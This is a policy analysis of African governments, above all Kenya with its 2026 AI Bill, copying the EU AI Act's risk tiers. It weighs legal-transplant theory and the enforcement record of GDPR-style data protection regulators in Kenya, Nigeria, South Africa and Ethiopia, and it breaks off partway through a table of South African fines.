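# Copying the EU's risk-based AI rules into countries with weak public institutions

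## The EU model, the countries copying it and the problem

Several African governments have drafted laws that sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems by the harm they could do and put heavier duties on the riskier ones. The design comes from the European Union, whose AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Lawyers call a rule or body of law taken from another country's legal system a legal transplant. The EU wrote its Act for states with established regulators. Some of the countries now borrowing it have few officials to enforce such rules and leave much of their policing, health care and teaching to private firms.

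Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill illustrates the difficulty. The Senate published the bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu, on 19 February 2026. It has four risk tiers, which the law firm Bowmans describes as "loosely modelled on the EU AI Act". One new official, the AI Commissioner, would be mainly responsible for applying them. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the Commissioner's office would classify AI systems, assess their risks, audit them, monitor them once they are on the market, investigate complaints, keep a public register and teach people about AI in every county. The high-risk tier covers healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration, which are most of the areas where AI is likely to affect Kenyans significantly.

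The bill sets no staffing level or budget for the office, which would depend on whatever the National Assembly allocates, plus grants and donations. Lyla Latif, a legal scholar at the University of Nairobi, thinks the office could not do its job on that money. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, Latif (2026) compares it with the Central Bank of Kenya, which does similar technical supervision for a single sector on an annual budget of billions of shillings.

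This bill may never become law, since a Senate committee has recommended that the house not proceed with it, as Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. Ethiopia also has a draft law, which bans some systems and regulates others by risk. Morocco has drafted a law too, and Egypt and Nigeria are considering legislation, according to allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), by the technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u. Over a dozen African states have a national AI policy or strategy, but very few have gone further.

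### The EU AI Act in outline

People usually picture the Act as a pyramid with four tiers. The top tier covers practices of unacceptable risk, which Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database.

The second tier covers high-risk systems, which firms may sell and use only if they fulfil certain duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product already regulated by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes biometric identification, school admissions, hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. The duties cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before the system goes on sale, it must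 also undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. The company that made the system often does this check itself.

Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. For example, chatbot makers must ensure users know they are talking to a machine, and makers of image generators must mark their systems' output. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, is minimal risk and attracts almost no new duties. The terms "limited" and "minimal" come from the European Commission's explanations of the Act, and the Act's articles do not use them as legal categories. Kenya's drafters wrote them into the bill as legal categories.

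The Act divides its duties between two parties. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. Providers have most of the duties. Deployers must follow the instructions, keep a competent person in charge and watch for problems. Before using a system, some must also write an impact assessment, which studies how it may affect people's rights. A clause-by-clause table by the law firm Oraro shows that Kenya's bill defines the same two parties in nearly the same words.

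Latif shows how awkward the division can get with the example of a diagnostic tool offered by a Kenyan hospital. An American company trained the underlying model, someone fine-tuned it in Ireland, a cloud company incorporated in the Netherlands hosts it, and a Kenyan technology company connects it to the hospital. Latif treats the Kenyan company as the deployer, and therefore responsible when the tool misses a disease. (If it sells the tool under its own name, it also appears to be a provider.) On her reading, the companies that built the model have no obligations under the bill. But the bill's definition of a provider isn't limited to Kenyan firms, and the difficulty is more practical. The Commissioner's main powers are to enter premises, demand records and issue orders, which are hard to use on a company with no office in the country. The EU can make compliance a condition of selling into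 a market that few large companies want to lose, while Kenya has much less leverage.

The Act is a single law for the whole EU, but national governments do most of the enforcing. Each member state has to name at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates systems already in use, and one notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that carry out conformity assessments. It must give these authorities enough money and skilled staff. The European Commission's AI Office deals with general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and with some systems that companies build on their own models. European standards organisations write the technical standards that turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements engineers can test. A government that copies the risk tiers does not get these institutions with them.

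### What applies in December 2026

Published timetables for the Act conflict, mostly because many predate July 2026, when the EU adopted an amending law, its "digital omnibus" on AI. That law entered into force on 27 July. The dates below follow the amended Article 113 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus | Applies now? |
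|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Two new bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| General-purpose models, national authorities, most penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output | Yes |
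| High-risk systems under Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk systems under Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The high-risk tier, the part of the Act that African drafters have found most attractive, does not yet apply to anyone in Europe. Once it does, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their makers change the design significantly. Providers and deployers of existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

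The EU's lawmakers explained the delay in the preamble to the omnibus. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities, which member states should have named by August 2025. The lawmakers concluded that keeping the old date would raise costs and put the rules at risk. Some of the richest governments in the world needed more time to set up the offices that the high-risk rules depend on, even though they already had a standards system. The clauses of Kenya's bill in Oraro's table contain no staged timetable.

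### What "weak institutions" means

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's ability to carry out its own laws. People who call a country's institutions weak may mean any of three different problems, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

The most obvious problem is a shortage of staff and money. A regulator with six employees cannot audit every hospital, bank and school that uses AI, even if the law is good.

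A regulator with plenty of staff may still lack the independence to act against a ministry or a company the government likes. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) describes the legal mandate of the Ethiopian AI Institute, which the government set up by regulation in 2022. The Institute may develop and sell AI products, draft national AI policy, help the police with AI-related crime and regulate private firms' AI research, so it can end up supervising its own competitors. Kenya's bill does better by declaring the Commissioner's office independent, which Latif considers the bill's most important contribution. The bill also limits the grounds for removing the Commissioner and requires the Public Service Commission to investigate first, but the President could then remove the Commissioner on a minister's recommendation.

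The remaining weakness is that regulators have little reach into daily life. An honest, well-paid regulator in the capital may never hear of a clinic that reads X-rays with a downloaded app, because the clinic has no licence and its patients do not know there is anyone to complain to.

The four main countries covered here differ a great deal on these points. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, gave South Africa about 80 in its 2025 edition, Kenya about 50, Nigeria a score in the mid-40s and Ethiopia less than 20. The index doesn't rate regulators, but it does cover the courts and the press, whose support a commissioner needs when she fines a ministry. Birth registration is a useful rough measure of the state's reach, since it shows what share of small children the state has on record. South Africa registers close to nine in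 ten. A 2022 survey found about three-quarters in Kenya, and a 2021 survey found a little over half in Nigeria. Ethiopia's figure was 3% in 2016 and has probably risen since.

The countries rank in the same order on both measures, but the gaps between them differ. Kenya is closer to South Africa in reach and closer to Nigeria in political freedom. Ethiopia ranks last on both measures but already has an AI institute with regulatory powers, which Kenya lacks. The generalization that African regulators are weak is too crude to predict much about how a copied law would fare in any one of these countries.

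### Private firms doing public work

Private firms deliver public services in two ways. Sometimes the state hires them, as when a health ministry pays a software company to run hospital records or a city pays guards to protect its buildings. The government signs a contract with the firm and remains responsible for the service, at least on paper. In other cases firms fill a gap that the state leaves. Parents pay a cheap private school because the public one is full or too far away, and households pay a security company because the police do not come. The difference matters because the EU Act and its copies contain public-sector duties, which apply only, or more strictly, when a public body uses AI. Drafters can extend such a duty to a hired firm through its contract, but the state has no contract with a school that parents pay directly. The school may still have the ordinary duties of a deployer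 of high-risk AI, but enforcing them depends on a regulator finding the school.

### What the two sides claim

Yilma and Mutung'u want African countries to have AI laws, but not ones copied from the EU. They argue that rules designed for mature markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights do not suit places where institutions are weak and data moves informally. Their main evidence is that many African countries have passed data protection laws but have either no authority to enforce them or one without the means to do so.

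Defenders tend to argue for parts of the borrowed law rather than for borrowing itself. Latif calls the bill necessary because mobile lenders in Kenya already use algorithms to decide who gets credit and on what terms, and the central bank's rules don't regulate how those decisions are made. She also thinks the bill's high-risk sectors are the right ones for Kenya. Oraro likes the risk tiers because they direct regulation to where it is needed and leave the rest of the industry room to grow. That argument is, if anything, stronger for a poorly funded regulator, which cannot monitor everything and so benefits more from a ready-made list of priorities.

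*Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Kenyan senators who rejected the bill worried instead that its fines, criminal penalties and constant compliance duties would push local developers out of a young market. This worry and the fear that nobody will enforce the law could both turn out to be right. A startup registered in Nairobi has an address and directors whom the bill would expose to prison, while the foreign company whose model it runs on has neither within the Commissioner's reach.

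## What the study of legal transplants predicts

Comparative lawyers have argued since the 1970s about what happens to a law when a second country adopts it. Their cases mostly concern contracts, marriage and trade unions, and often involve one rich country copying another. They are still useful for thinking about a copied AI law, because the dispute is over which parts of a law can be transferred to another country.

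### Four views on borrowing

Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, held the most optimistic view. In his 1974 book *Legal Transplants*, he argued that most legal change comes from borrowing. His largest example is Roman law. Lawyers across Western Europe adopted its rules centuries after the western empire had collapsed, in societies with a different economy and religion, and the rules worked. Watson attributed this to lawyers' professional habits. Judges and drafters need authority for their decisions, and a rule from a respected foreign system supplies it, so lawyers prefer borrowing a rule to inventing one. His claim was narrower than his critics sometimes suggest. He thought that only the part of a law that people can write down moves between countries, and he accepted that a rule changes somewhat when it does.

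If Watson is right, a Kenyan senator who borrows the EU's risk tiers is doing what legislators have always done. But Watson's evidence comes mostly from private law, the rules on contracts and property that courts apply when one person sues another. Gunther Teubner's *Legal Irritants* (1998) cites William Ewald's work on the American Revolution. That work roughly fits Watson's account for private law but contradicts it for public law, which politics remade. The EU AI Act is mostly public law, and government officials have to enforce it.

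Otto Kahn-Freund's *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law* (1974) places laws on a scale by how easily they can move between countries. At one end are laws that transfer as easily as a carburettor moves from one car to another, and at the other are laws that a country may reject as a body may reject a transplanted kidney. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu had thought that nearly every law was hard to transfer, because climate, religion and custom tied it to one people. Kahn-Freund believed that industry, cities and television had worn away most of those ties, at least among developed countries, and that politics had become the main obstacle. Anyone who borrows a rule should therefore ask how far it depends on a distribution of power that exists abroad but not at home.

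Kahn-Freund's main example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed heavily from American labour law. In the United States, a collective agreement was usually a formal document covering one plant, and a court could interpret it like any other contract. British agreements were often loose resolutions reached in continuing negotiations, so treating them as contracts made little sense. The Act also gave judges decisions, such as which union an employer should recognise, that Kahn-Freund thought ministers should make and defend in Parliament. He expected the British system to reject these parts, and Parliament repealed the Act in 1974. The repeal is limited evidence that he was right, because the unions had many reasons to oppose the Act besides its American origin.

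Britain's Industrial Relations Act 1971 gave workers protection against unfair dismissal, a diluted version of a German law, and that protection survived the Act's repeal. Kahn-Freund had expected standards for the treatment of individuals to transfer more easily than rules about who decides. By his distinction, the EU AI Act's duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot should be fairly easy to copy, while its system of national authorities, approved assessment bodies and standards organisations should be much harder. Institutions can transfer in favourable conditions, and he noted that many European countries had adopted the French model of a separate administrative court. He was sometimes too hopeful, as when he praised Kenya's 1968 plans to codify its family law as a success. Kenya did not bring its marriage laws into one statute until 2014.

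Pierre Legrand's *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997) rejected the idea that rules move at all. He argued that a rule consists of words and the meaning a legal culture gives them, and that only the words can be copied into another country. His *European Legal Systems Are Not Converging* (1996) had already applied this to Europe, where similar rules hide deep differences between English and continental legal thinking. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) gives the example of a law against stealing. Every society can enact one, but where people share land, somebody has to decide whether overgrazing it is theft, and judges with different ideas of property will decide differently. Similarly, a rule that a competent person must oversee an AI system means one thing in a hospital with a technical department and another in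 a clinic with a single nurse.

Teubner objected that many legal institutions have moved between Western countries quickly and smoothly, and that Legrand had little evidence for such a sweeping claim. Legrand's thesis is also very hard to test, because if a copied law works well, he can still reply that it has become a different law.

Teubner proposed replacing the term "legal transplant" with "legal irritant". His example is the duty to act in good faith. German courts had built a large body of law on it, including duties to share information, cooperate and sometimes renegotiate a contract when circumstances changed. These duties suited an economy of long-term bank finance, strong trade associations and lasting ties between firms. British companies dealt with each other more at arm's length, and British judges had called such a duty unworkable. A European directive then put a good-faith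 test into British consumer contracts. Teubner expected British law to keep the test but give it a meaning different from the German one. He guessed that judges would turn it into a limit on abuses by powerful firms, that businesses would adjust in their own ways, and that each change would provoke another. He expected the strongest reactions to rules closely tied to how another field, such as business, medicine or politics, already works.

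Nearly every law has side effects, so Teubner's view is useful only if it helps predict where they will appear. One possible case is Ethiopia, whose AI Institute may sell AI products itself. If a law modelled on the EU's let the Institute decide which systems are high-risk, the Institute could use the risk tiers to put heavy duties on its competitors, which the EU did not intend.

### A comparison of forty-nine countries

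Berkowitz and colleagues tried to measure whether it matters how a country borrows its law. They classified forty-nine non-socialist countries by how each had acquired its formal legal system, in most cases during the nineteenth century. Ten, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, were "origins" that had developed their law largely at home, and the other thirty-nine were transplants.

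A transplant counted as receptive if the country had adapted the foreign law to local circumstances or at least made an informed choice between models, as Japan did when it drafted codes on French lines and then turned mainly to German ones. It also counted if the population already knew the law's basic principles, as British settlers in Australia did. Eleven countries were receptive and twenty-eight were not. One of the twenty-eight was Colombia, which copied a Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Colombia dropped the rule that new corporations needed state approval, apparently without considering what the rule was for, and brought it back at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed it.

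The outcome was an index of "legality", which combines ratings from 1980 to 1995 of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that a government will seize property or break contracts. The fitted equation is short:

legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if an unreceptive transplant) − 2.1 (if its law belongs to the French family) + 4.3 (if a member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries)

Legality scores ranged from 8.5 to 21.9. Unreceptive borrowing lowered a country's score by about three points, or 0.7 of a standard deviation, while receptive borrowers did no worse than the countries where the laws originated. Lower legality was associated with lower income. By these estimates, Colombia's income per head in 1994 would have been about $3,800 instead of $1,400 if it had borrowed receptively.

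That last figure is not very reliable. Several countries count as receptive because British settlers brought English law with them and took power from the people already living there, so the coding also captures European settlement and everything else the settlers brought. Eighteen of the twenty-one origins and receptive transplants were OECD members, against four of the twenty-eight unreceptive transplants, so few countries can be used to separate the effect of membership from that of receptiveness. Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan all count as unreceptive, though they became rich and have effective governments. Berkowitz and colleagues recoded doubtful cases, such as Mexico, Spain and the United States, and got nearly the same result. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on a few coding decisions, but the other problems remain.

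The equation is also a limited guide to African AI laws. All five African countries in the sample (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe) count as unreceptive. Four of them have the same score, 13.7, and Egypt scores lower because of its French law, so the equation can't explain why a regulator might succeed in South Africa and fail in Nigeria. It also concerns the transplant of whole legal systems, many of them imposed by conquest, which differs from a parliament voting for one statute.

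The test for an informed choice is more useful to a legislator than the estimate. By that test, the Kenyan senators who examined their AI bill and recommended shelving it acted as a receptive borrower should. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously suggest borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or spending heavily on legal information and training before adopting the law. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have a largely English legal background, so they would need to do the latter before adopting an EU law.

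### Form without function

The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" (isomorphic means "of the same shape") for one way that borrowing fails. They compare it to harmless snakes that escape predators because they have the colours of venomous ones. A government can likewise gain legitimacy by passing a model law and opening an agency with the right name, even if the agency does little.

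Mimicry works because a donor or investor can check in an afternoon whether a country has an AI law, but needs much longer to find out whether anyone enforces it. If the praise and money arrive when the law passes, the government has less reason to pay for enforcement. Mimicry therefore differs from a plain shortage of money, because extra funding should improve a regulator that merely lacks it but may change little at an agency whose existence has already won the praise and money. This can happen without cynicism, since officials may sincerely believe that passing the law is the hard part.

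Post-Soviet Russia is close to a textbook case of importing a law without changing practice. As Berkowitz and colleagues recount, it adopted the most sophisticated company law in its region, but shareholders' rights were still systematically violated. Private firms can also adopt a legal form in name only. In early twentieth-century China, many businesses called themselves limited liability companies while remaining unincorporated family firms. A company required to write an AI impact assessment could likewise fill in a template and change nothing.

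Mimicry is hard to identify in a new agency, because one that will eventually work looks much like one that never will. Few people take EU member states' delay in naming their AI authorities as evidence of mimicry, and accusing an African regulator of it in its second year would be equally premature.

### Why governments copy the EU

The simplest reason to copy the EU's AI law is that it already exists. Writing one from nothing takes lawyers and engineers whom many governments don't have. Marco Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, adds that a country short of expertise may copy the EU in order to free-ride on its regulators. If the two laws match, an official in Nairobi can use European guidance, technical standards and court rulings that Kenya didn't pay to produce. This is probably the best practical argument for copying closely, since each local change to the text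 makes the European material less useful. But the benefit depends on the Nairobi office having staff with time to read that material.

Trade is another motive, though a weaker one for AI than for data protection. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, personal data can flow freely to a foreign country if the European Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. A government that copies the GDPR can therefore hope for a specific benefit. The AI Act has no equivalent. The EU already includes data protection and cybersecurity clauses in its trade agreements, and Almada expects AI clauses to follow, but that is a much vaguer benefit.

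Foreign advice also plays a part. Germany's development agency, GIZ, supported the drafting of Rwanda's national AI policy, for example, and advisers tend to suggest the models they know. Governments want to look modern too, and whatever happens afterwards, a minister who announces a law like Europe's tells investors that the country is a serious place to do business.

According to *Legal Origin Theory and the transplant effect* (2018), a transplant's success depends on the motives behind it and on local demand for it. None of the four motives above depends on Kenyans having complained about algorithms. But there may also be local demand, since the mobile lenders that worry Latif are a domestic problem.

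### Two ways EU rules spread

Many writers call all of this the "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined for something narrower. In the *de facto* Brussels effect, a multinational company follows EU rules everywhere because running one version of its product is cheaper than running several and the EU market is too valuable to leave. Governments elsewhere need not act. In the *de jure* effect, companies that already follow the EU rules lobby their own governments to adopt similar ones. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Beyond Borders* (Musthafa and Arundhati, 2025) uses *de jure* more loosely, for any country that writes provisions of the Act into its own law.

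Kenya's bill is an example of the Brussels effect in that looser sense, but probably not in Bradford's, since there is little sign of large companies pressing for it. It looks like an ordinary legal transplant, without the commercial incentives that make the Brussels effect so powerful.

The *de facto* route is attractive to a country with a weak regulator because the company does the work. If an American firm makes its hiring software safer for the EU and sells the same version in Lagos, Nigerians benefit without a Nigerian inspector. But this covers only what the provider builds into the product. The deployer's duties depend on the hospital or employer that uses it. Companies also have little reason to meet the high-risk rules in Lagos before the EU's own postponed deadlines.

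Almada gives several reasons to expect the AI Act to spread less than the GDPR did. Many of the Act's mechanisms come from the EU's product safety system, which has developed over decades. Few countries have the resources to reproduce its network of regulators and standards organisations. By comparison, a government can meet most of the GDPR's requirements by setting up a single data protection authority.

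The Act also contains compromises that make sense only in Europe. The EU's powers are strongest over its single market, which helps explain why it regulates AI as a product, although the Commission's expert group had recommended a principles-based approach adapted to each sector. The rules on general-purpose models came out of a late dispute in which France and Germany wanted to protect local start-ups. Kenya has neither the EU's legal limits nor this dispute to settle, so it has less reason to adopt the resulting rules.

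The Act is also less strict than its reputation suggests. The Commission expects only 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to fall under the high-risk rules, and the demands on most others are light. A company that satisfies the EU may therefore still fall short of other countries' rules, so it has less reason to use the EU version of its system everywhere. Governments can also choose other models, such as Brazil's AI bill and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which both put more weight on individual rights.

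Almada made these arguments in January 2025 and admitted that there was little evidence either way. Kenya's bill has since provided some evidence against them, because it copies the EU's definitions almost word for word. The bill's poor reception in the Senate fits them better.

### Predictions about a copied AI law

No African country has had an AI law of this kind for long enough to test these theories. The closest evidence is the record of African data protection laws modelled on the GDPR, several of which have been in force for years. Four predictions follow from the arguments above.

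1. Duties that a company can carry out alone will work sooner than duties that need a new public institution. Chatbots will start to identify themselves before anyone independently checks a diagnostic tool. This is Kahn-Freund's scale applied to AI, and a country that quickly built up competent assessment bodies from nothing would count against it.

2. Countries that rework the text, or train judges and officials before it takes effect, will enforce it better than countries that copy it closely. If close copies do equally well wherever the regulator has staff and independence, then state capacity matters more than a good fit, and critics of copying are attacking the wrong thing.

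3. Where governments copy for show, the visible parts will appear quickly and the rest very slowly. The statute, the commissioner and the website will exist long before the first inspection or the first penalty against a ministry. A delay of a year or two proves nothing. The sign to look for is a regulator whose budget grows while its enforcement doesn't.

4. If copying is a good idea, a small regulator will achieve more with a borrowed law than it could with a home-made one. It might, for instance, ask a foreign company for the technical file that the company had already prepared for the EU, and get it (foreign buyers may also demand such papers in their contracts). Courts might settle local cases with the help of European rulings, and citizens might win complaints under clauses that their own parliament had barely debated. Even a draw would favour copying to some extent, because a borrowed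 law is cheaper to write.

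## How data protection laws modelled on the GDPR have worked in Africa

Many African governments have already copied one EU digital law, the GDPR. It gives people rights over their personal data, puts duties on whoever collects that data, and requires every member state to have a data protection authority to enforce the law. A copied AI law would rely on similar arrangements, with one regulator in the capital, duties that companies mostly carry out alone, and a written impact assessment before some risky uses.

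The data laws are an imperfect test of copying EU rules, though. A single office can do most of what the GDPR requires of a state, as Almada pointed out, so a country could do well at data protection and still struggle with AI. Some African data laws are also older than the GDPR. Tunisia and Burkina Faso passed theirs in 2004, and many French-speaking countries were among the earliest to legislate, according to Data Protection Africa's *Mapping the progress (and delays) for data protection in Africa*. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) dates from 2013 and draws on the EU directive that the GDPR later replaced.

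### Laws and authorities across the continent

In April 2026, CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, listed 44 African countries with a data protection law and 37 with an operational authority. A count by the payments company Yellow Card, reported in WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026), gave 45 and 39. The totals change as countries pass new laws. Djibouti and the Gambia did so in 2025 and Burundi in January 2026, according to Tech Economy's *Paradigm Initiative calls out African countries yet to enact data protection laws*. The count of authorities also depends on what qualifies as operational, since an authority with a chairperson but no office might be included in one count but not another.

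By either count, only six or seven countries have a data protection law but no working authority. This weakens the part of Yilma and Mutung'u's evidence in allAfrica about missing authorities. Their evidence about authorities that lack the means to enforce the law needs checking country by country.

One hoped-for benefit of these laws is an EU adequacy decision, which lets personal data flow freely from Europe. No African country had won one when the law firm Gide reviewed the field, and Kenya's regulator still lists such decisions among its future plans.

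### From law to regulator

| | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Data Protection Act, November 2019 | Regulation, January 2019; Act, June 2023 | POPIA, November 2013 |
| Regulator starts | November 2020 | February 2022 | December 2016 |
| Delay | 1 year | 3 years | 3 years |
| Latest yearly caseload | 2,071 complaints | 146 investigations | Over 3,800 complaints |
| Highest fine | KSh 5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | ₦10 million or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher (for major data users) | R10 million |

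The Nigerian government's IT development agency issued the country's 2019 data protection regulation and enforced it until a separate bureau took over. The regulation followed the GDPR closely, sometimes almost word for word, but according to Techpoint Africa's *Africa’s AI policy* it left out the duty to report data breaches and the safeguards on automated decisions. The 2023 Data Protection Act turned the bureau into the Nigeria Data Protection Commission and gave people a right to human review of automated decisions that significantly affect them.

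South Africa took the longest. Its Information Regulator could not fully enforce POPIA until nearly eight years after the Act was passed. The Regulator had members from December 2016, but the Act's main duties took effect only in July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply.

Ethiopia legislated late and tried to avoid the delay of setting up a new regulator. Its Personal Data Protection Proclamation of July 2024 made the existing telecoms regulator, the Ethiopian Communications Authority, responsible for enforcement. 5A Law Firm's *AI, Personal Data Protection, And Corporate Liability In Ethiopia* (2026) lists duties similar to the GDPR's, including reporting breaches within 72 hours and offering human review of significant automated decisions. Using an existing office saves years and recruitment costs, but the officials who protect personal data also regulate telecoms, in a country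 where the state owns the biggest operator. The law is still too new to have much of an enforcement record.

### Money and staff

Kenya's figures are the most detailed. The *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* shows a budget of KSh 860.3 million (about $6.7 million) for the year to June 2025. The office appears to have about a hundred staff, since the auditor put two employees at roughly 2% of the workforce. The state grant fell from KSh 857 million to KSh 810 million in a year, and fees made up the rest of the budget. The Treasury released the money late, through the government's ICT department, and a national awareness programme meant for all 47 counties reached 22 because funds ran short.

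The office's strategic plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost KSh 12.6 billion, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. That is about KSh 2.5 billion a year, nearly three times the office's actual budget.

The office spent KSh 149 million on advertising, printing and awareness campaigns, and KSh 42 million on investigations and enforcement, not including investigators' salaries. The campaigns are useful because people who have never heard of the law cannot complain under it. Still, these accounts make it hard to assume that extra funding would go to enforcement.

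South Africa's Information Regulator has a similar budget in dollars but a different problem, which is keeping its specialists. Its *2026/2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) reproduces a budget of R110.8 million (about $6 million) for 2024/25, including R81.5 million for salaries. Even so, its chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, wrote that the pay was uncompetitive and that private firms kept hiring the specialists the Regulator had trained. The plan's list of weaknesses includes low morale, no regional offices, no call centre and no automated system for tracking cases. The chief executive told ITWeb that a budget of R135 million for a later year was still insufficient.

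The same plan shows a worrying decline in how promptly the Regulator expects to act on recommendations from its Enforcement Committee, which considers the cases the Regulator refers to it. The Regulator dealt with all the recommendations on time in 2024/25, expected to deal with 60% on time in 2025/26 and set itself a target of 40% for 2026/27.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that its "compliance revenue" rose from ₦94.4 million in 2022 to ₦4.99 billion in 2025. This money comes from compliance fees as well as sanctions, according to Digital Times Nigeria. Private firms do much of the compliance checking. The Commission licenses them to help companies prepare and file yearly audits, an arrangement that the GDPR doesn't contain. The number of these firms rose from 138 in 2022 to 306 in 2025. The Commission's annual report has chapters on training and partnerships but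 none on its own staff numbers or spending.

Between 2024 and 2025 the Commission's revenue more than tripled, while its investigations fell from 213 to 146 and the audits filed with it fell from 4,691 to 3,327. This pattern is a warning sign that the law was copied for show, but it may instead reflect a long directive the Commission issued in March 2025, which set new filing fees and gave organisations six months to prepare. The 2026 figures will be a better test.

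### Duties that companies carry out alone

Nigeria's experience offers some support for the prediction, based on Kahn-Freund, that duties a company can carry out alone would work first. Techpoint Africa credits the 2019 Regulation with making companies pay closer attention to how they handle data and with creating work for data protection officers, the employees or consultants who look after compliance. The Commission had verified 1,928 of these officers by 2022 and 7,000 by 2025.

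The Nigeria Data Protection Commission complained that organisations often copy and paste their privacy notices without matching them to what they do with people's data. Many also leave out the human review that Nigeria's data protection act requires for important automated decisions, above all in credit scoring, and some skip the impact assessment for high-risk uses. The people affected rarely know that a machine made the decision. These findings are probably the most useful here for anyone drafting an AI law, because the EU AI Act also relies on human oversight and self-assessment.

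Basic paperwork is also patchy in Kenya and South Africa. Kenya's data protection office registered 6,965 organisations that handle personal data in 2024/25, against a target of 10,000, and reviewed 76 impact assessments. In South Africa, 41% of public bodies but only 2% of private bodies had registered the information officers the law requires, according to the Information Regulator's *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025). The Regulator therefore has no named contact at nearly all of the country's roughly two million registered private bodies.

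### What happens to a complaint

Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner must deal with a complaint within 90 days. In its *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), an application for an international prize, it reports resolving 7,497 of the 7,611 complaints it had received by the end of May 2025.

Complaints counted as "resolved" ended in different ways. By January 2026 the office had issued 357 determinations (formal decisions on complaints), 134 enforcement notices and 20 penalty notices, according to Capital Business' *ODPC issues 184 compensation orders to data protection complainants* (2026). Fewer than one complaint in twenty had therefore ended in a formal decision. Many of the others presumably ended in mediation or an informal settlement, which may suit someone who only wants a lender to stop calling. Ndungu (2025), in *Unauthorised marketing, consent violations top ODPC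 2024 Determinations report*, described how the office had presented her own case against a credit company as an example of alternative dispute resolution, though she wasn't sure that it was one.

The compensation orders may be the most valuable part of the Kenyan record. The data protection office issued 184 of them, about nine times the number of penalty notices, and the money goes to the person whose data the organisation misused. An order doesn't guarantee payment, so the office would need to publish how many complainants have received their money.

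South Africa's Regulator received over 3,800 complaints last year, according to a September briefing reported by the law firm Michalsons (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025. That is roughly 300 per 100,000 people in Ireland, compared with 6 in South Africa and 4 in Kenya. The comparison overstates the gap, because Ireland's commission polices many of the big American technology companies for the whole EU and may count some simple queries as cases. But a gap of fifty times or more is hard to explain by differences in definition. Kenyans and South Africans surely have as much to complain about, so the more likely reason is that few of them know about their regulator or expect it to help.

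### Fines issued and fines paid

Kenya's data protection office issued its best-known penalties in September 2023. It fined Mulla Pride, a digital lender, KSh 2.975 million for using contact details taken from third parties to send threatening messages. It also fined Roma School KSh 4.55 million for posting pictures of pupils without their parents' consent, and a Nairobi nightspot KSh 1.85 million for publishing a customer's photograph.

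The three fines came to almost KSh 9.4 million, but the office's accounts for that financial year show no income from fines. The following year's accounts show KSh 754,454, less than a sixth of one maximum penalty. Kenya's regulator therefore appears not to collect most of the penalties it issues, although some of the money may have gone straight to the Treasury, or the organisations may still have been contesting the fines.

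Even the number of penalties is uncertain. The annual report bound with the Office of the Auditor-General's audit gives seven penalty notices for 2024/25 in one place and twenty in another. The Commissioner announced a running total of twenty in January 2026, so seven is more likely to be the figure for the year.

South Africa's law is designed to make fines rare. The Regulator normally has to issue an enforcement notice first, and an organisation that obeys the notice in time avoids a fine for the original breach. The Regulator's first fine, R5 million in July 2023, went to the justice department, and the Regulator was still administratively a branch of that department. Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2026 Q2* (2026) and Michalsons describe what happened to five other fines.

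| Organisation | State or private | Fine | Outcome by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Basic Education | State | R5 million | Court set it aside; Regulator still trying to appeal |
| Blouberg Local Municipality | State | R500,000 | Court halved it |
| Electoral Commission | State | R100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | Private | R100,000 | Paid |
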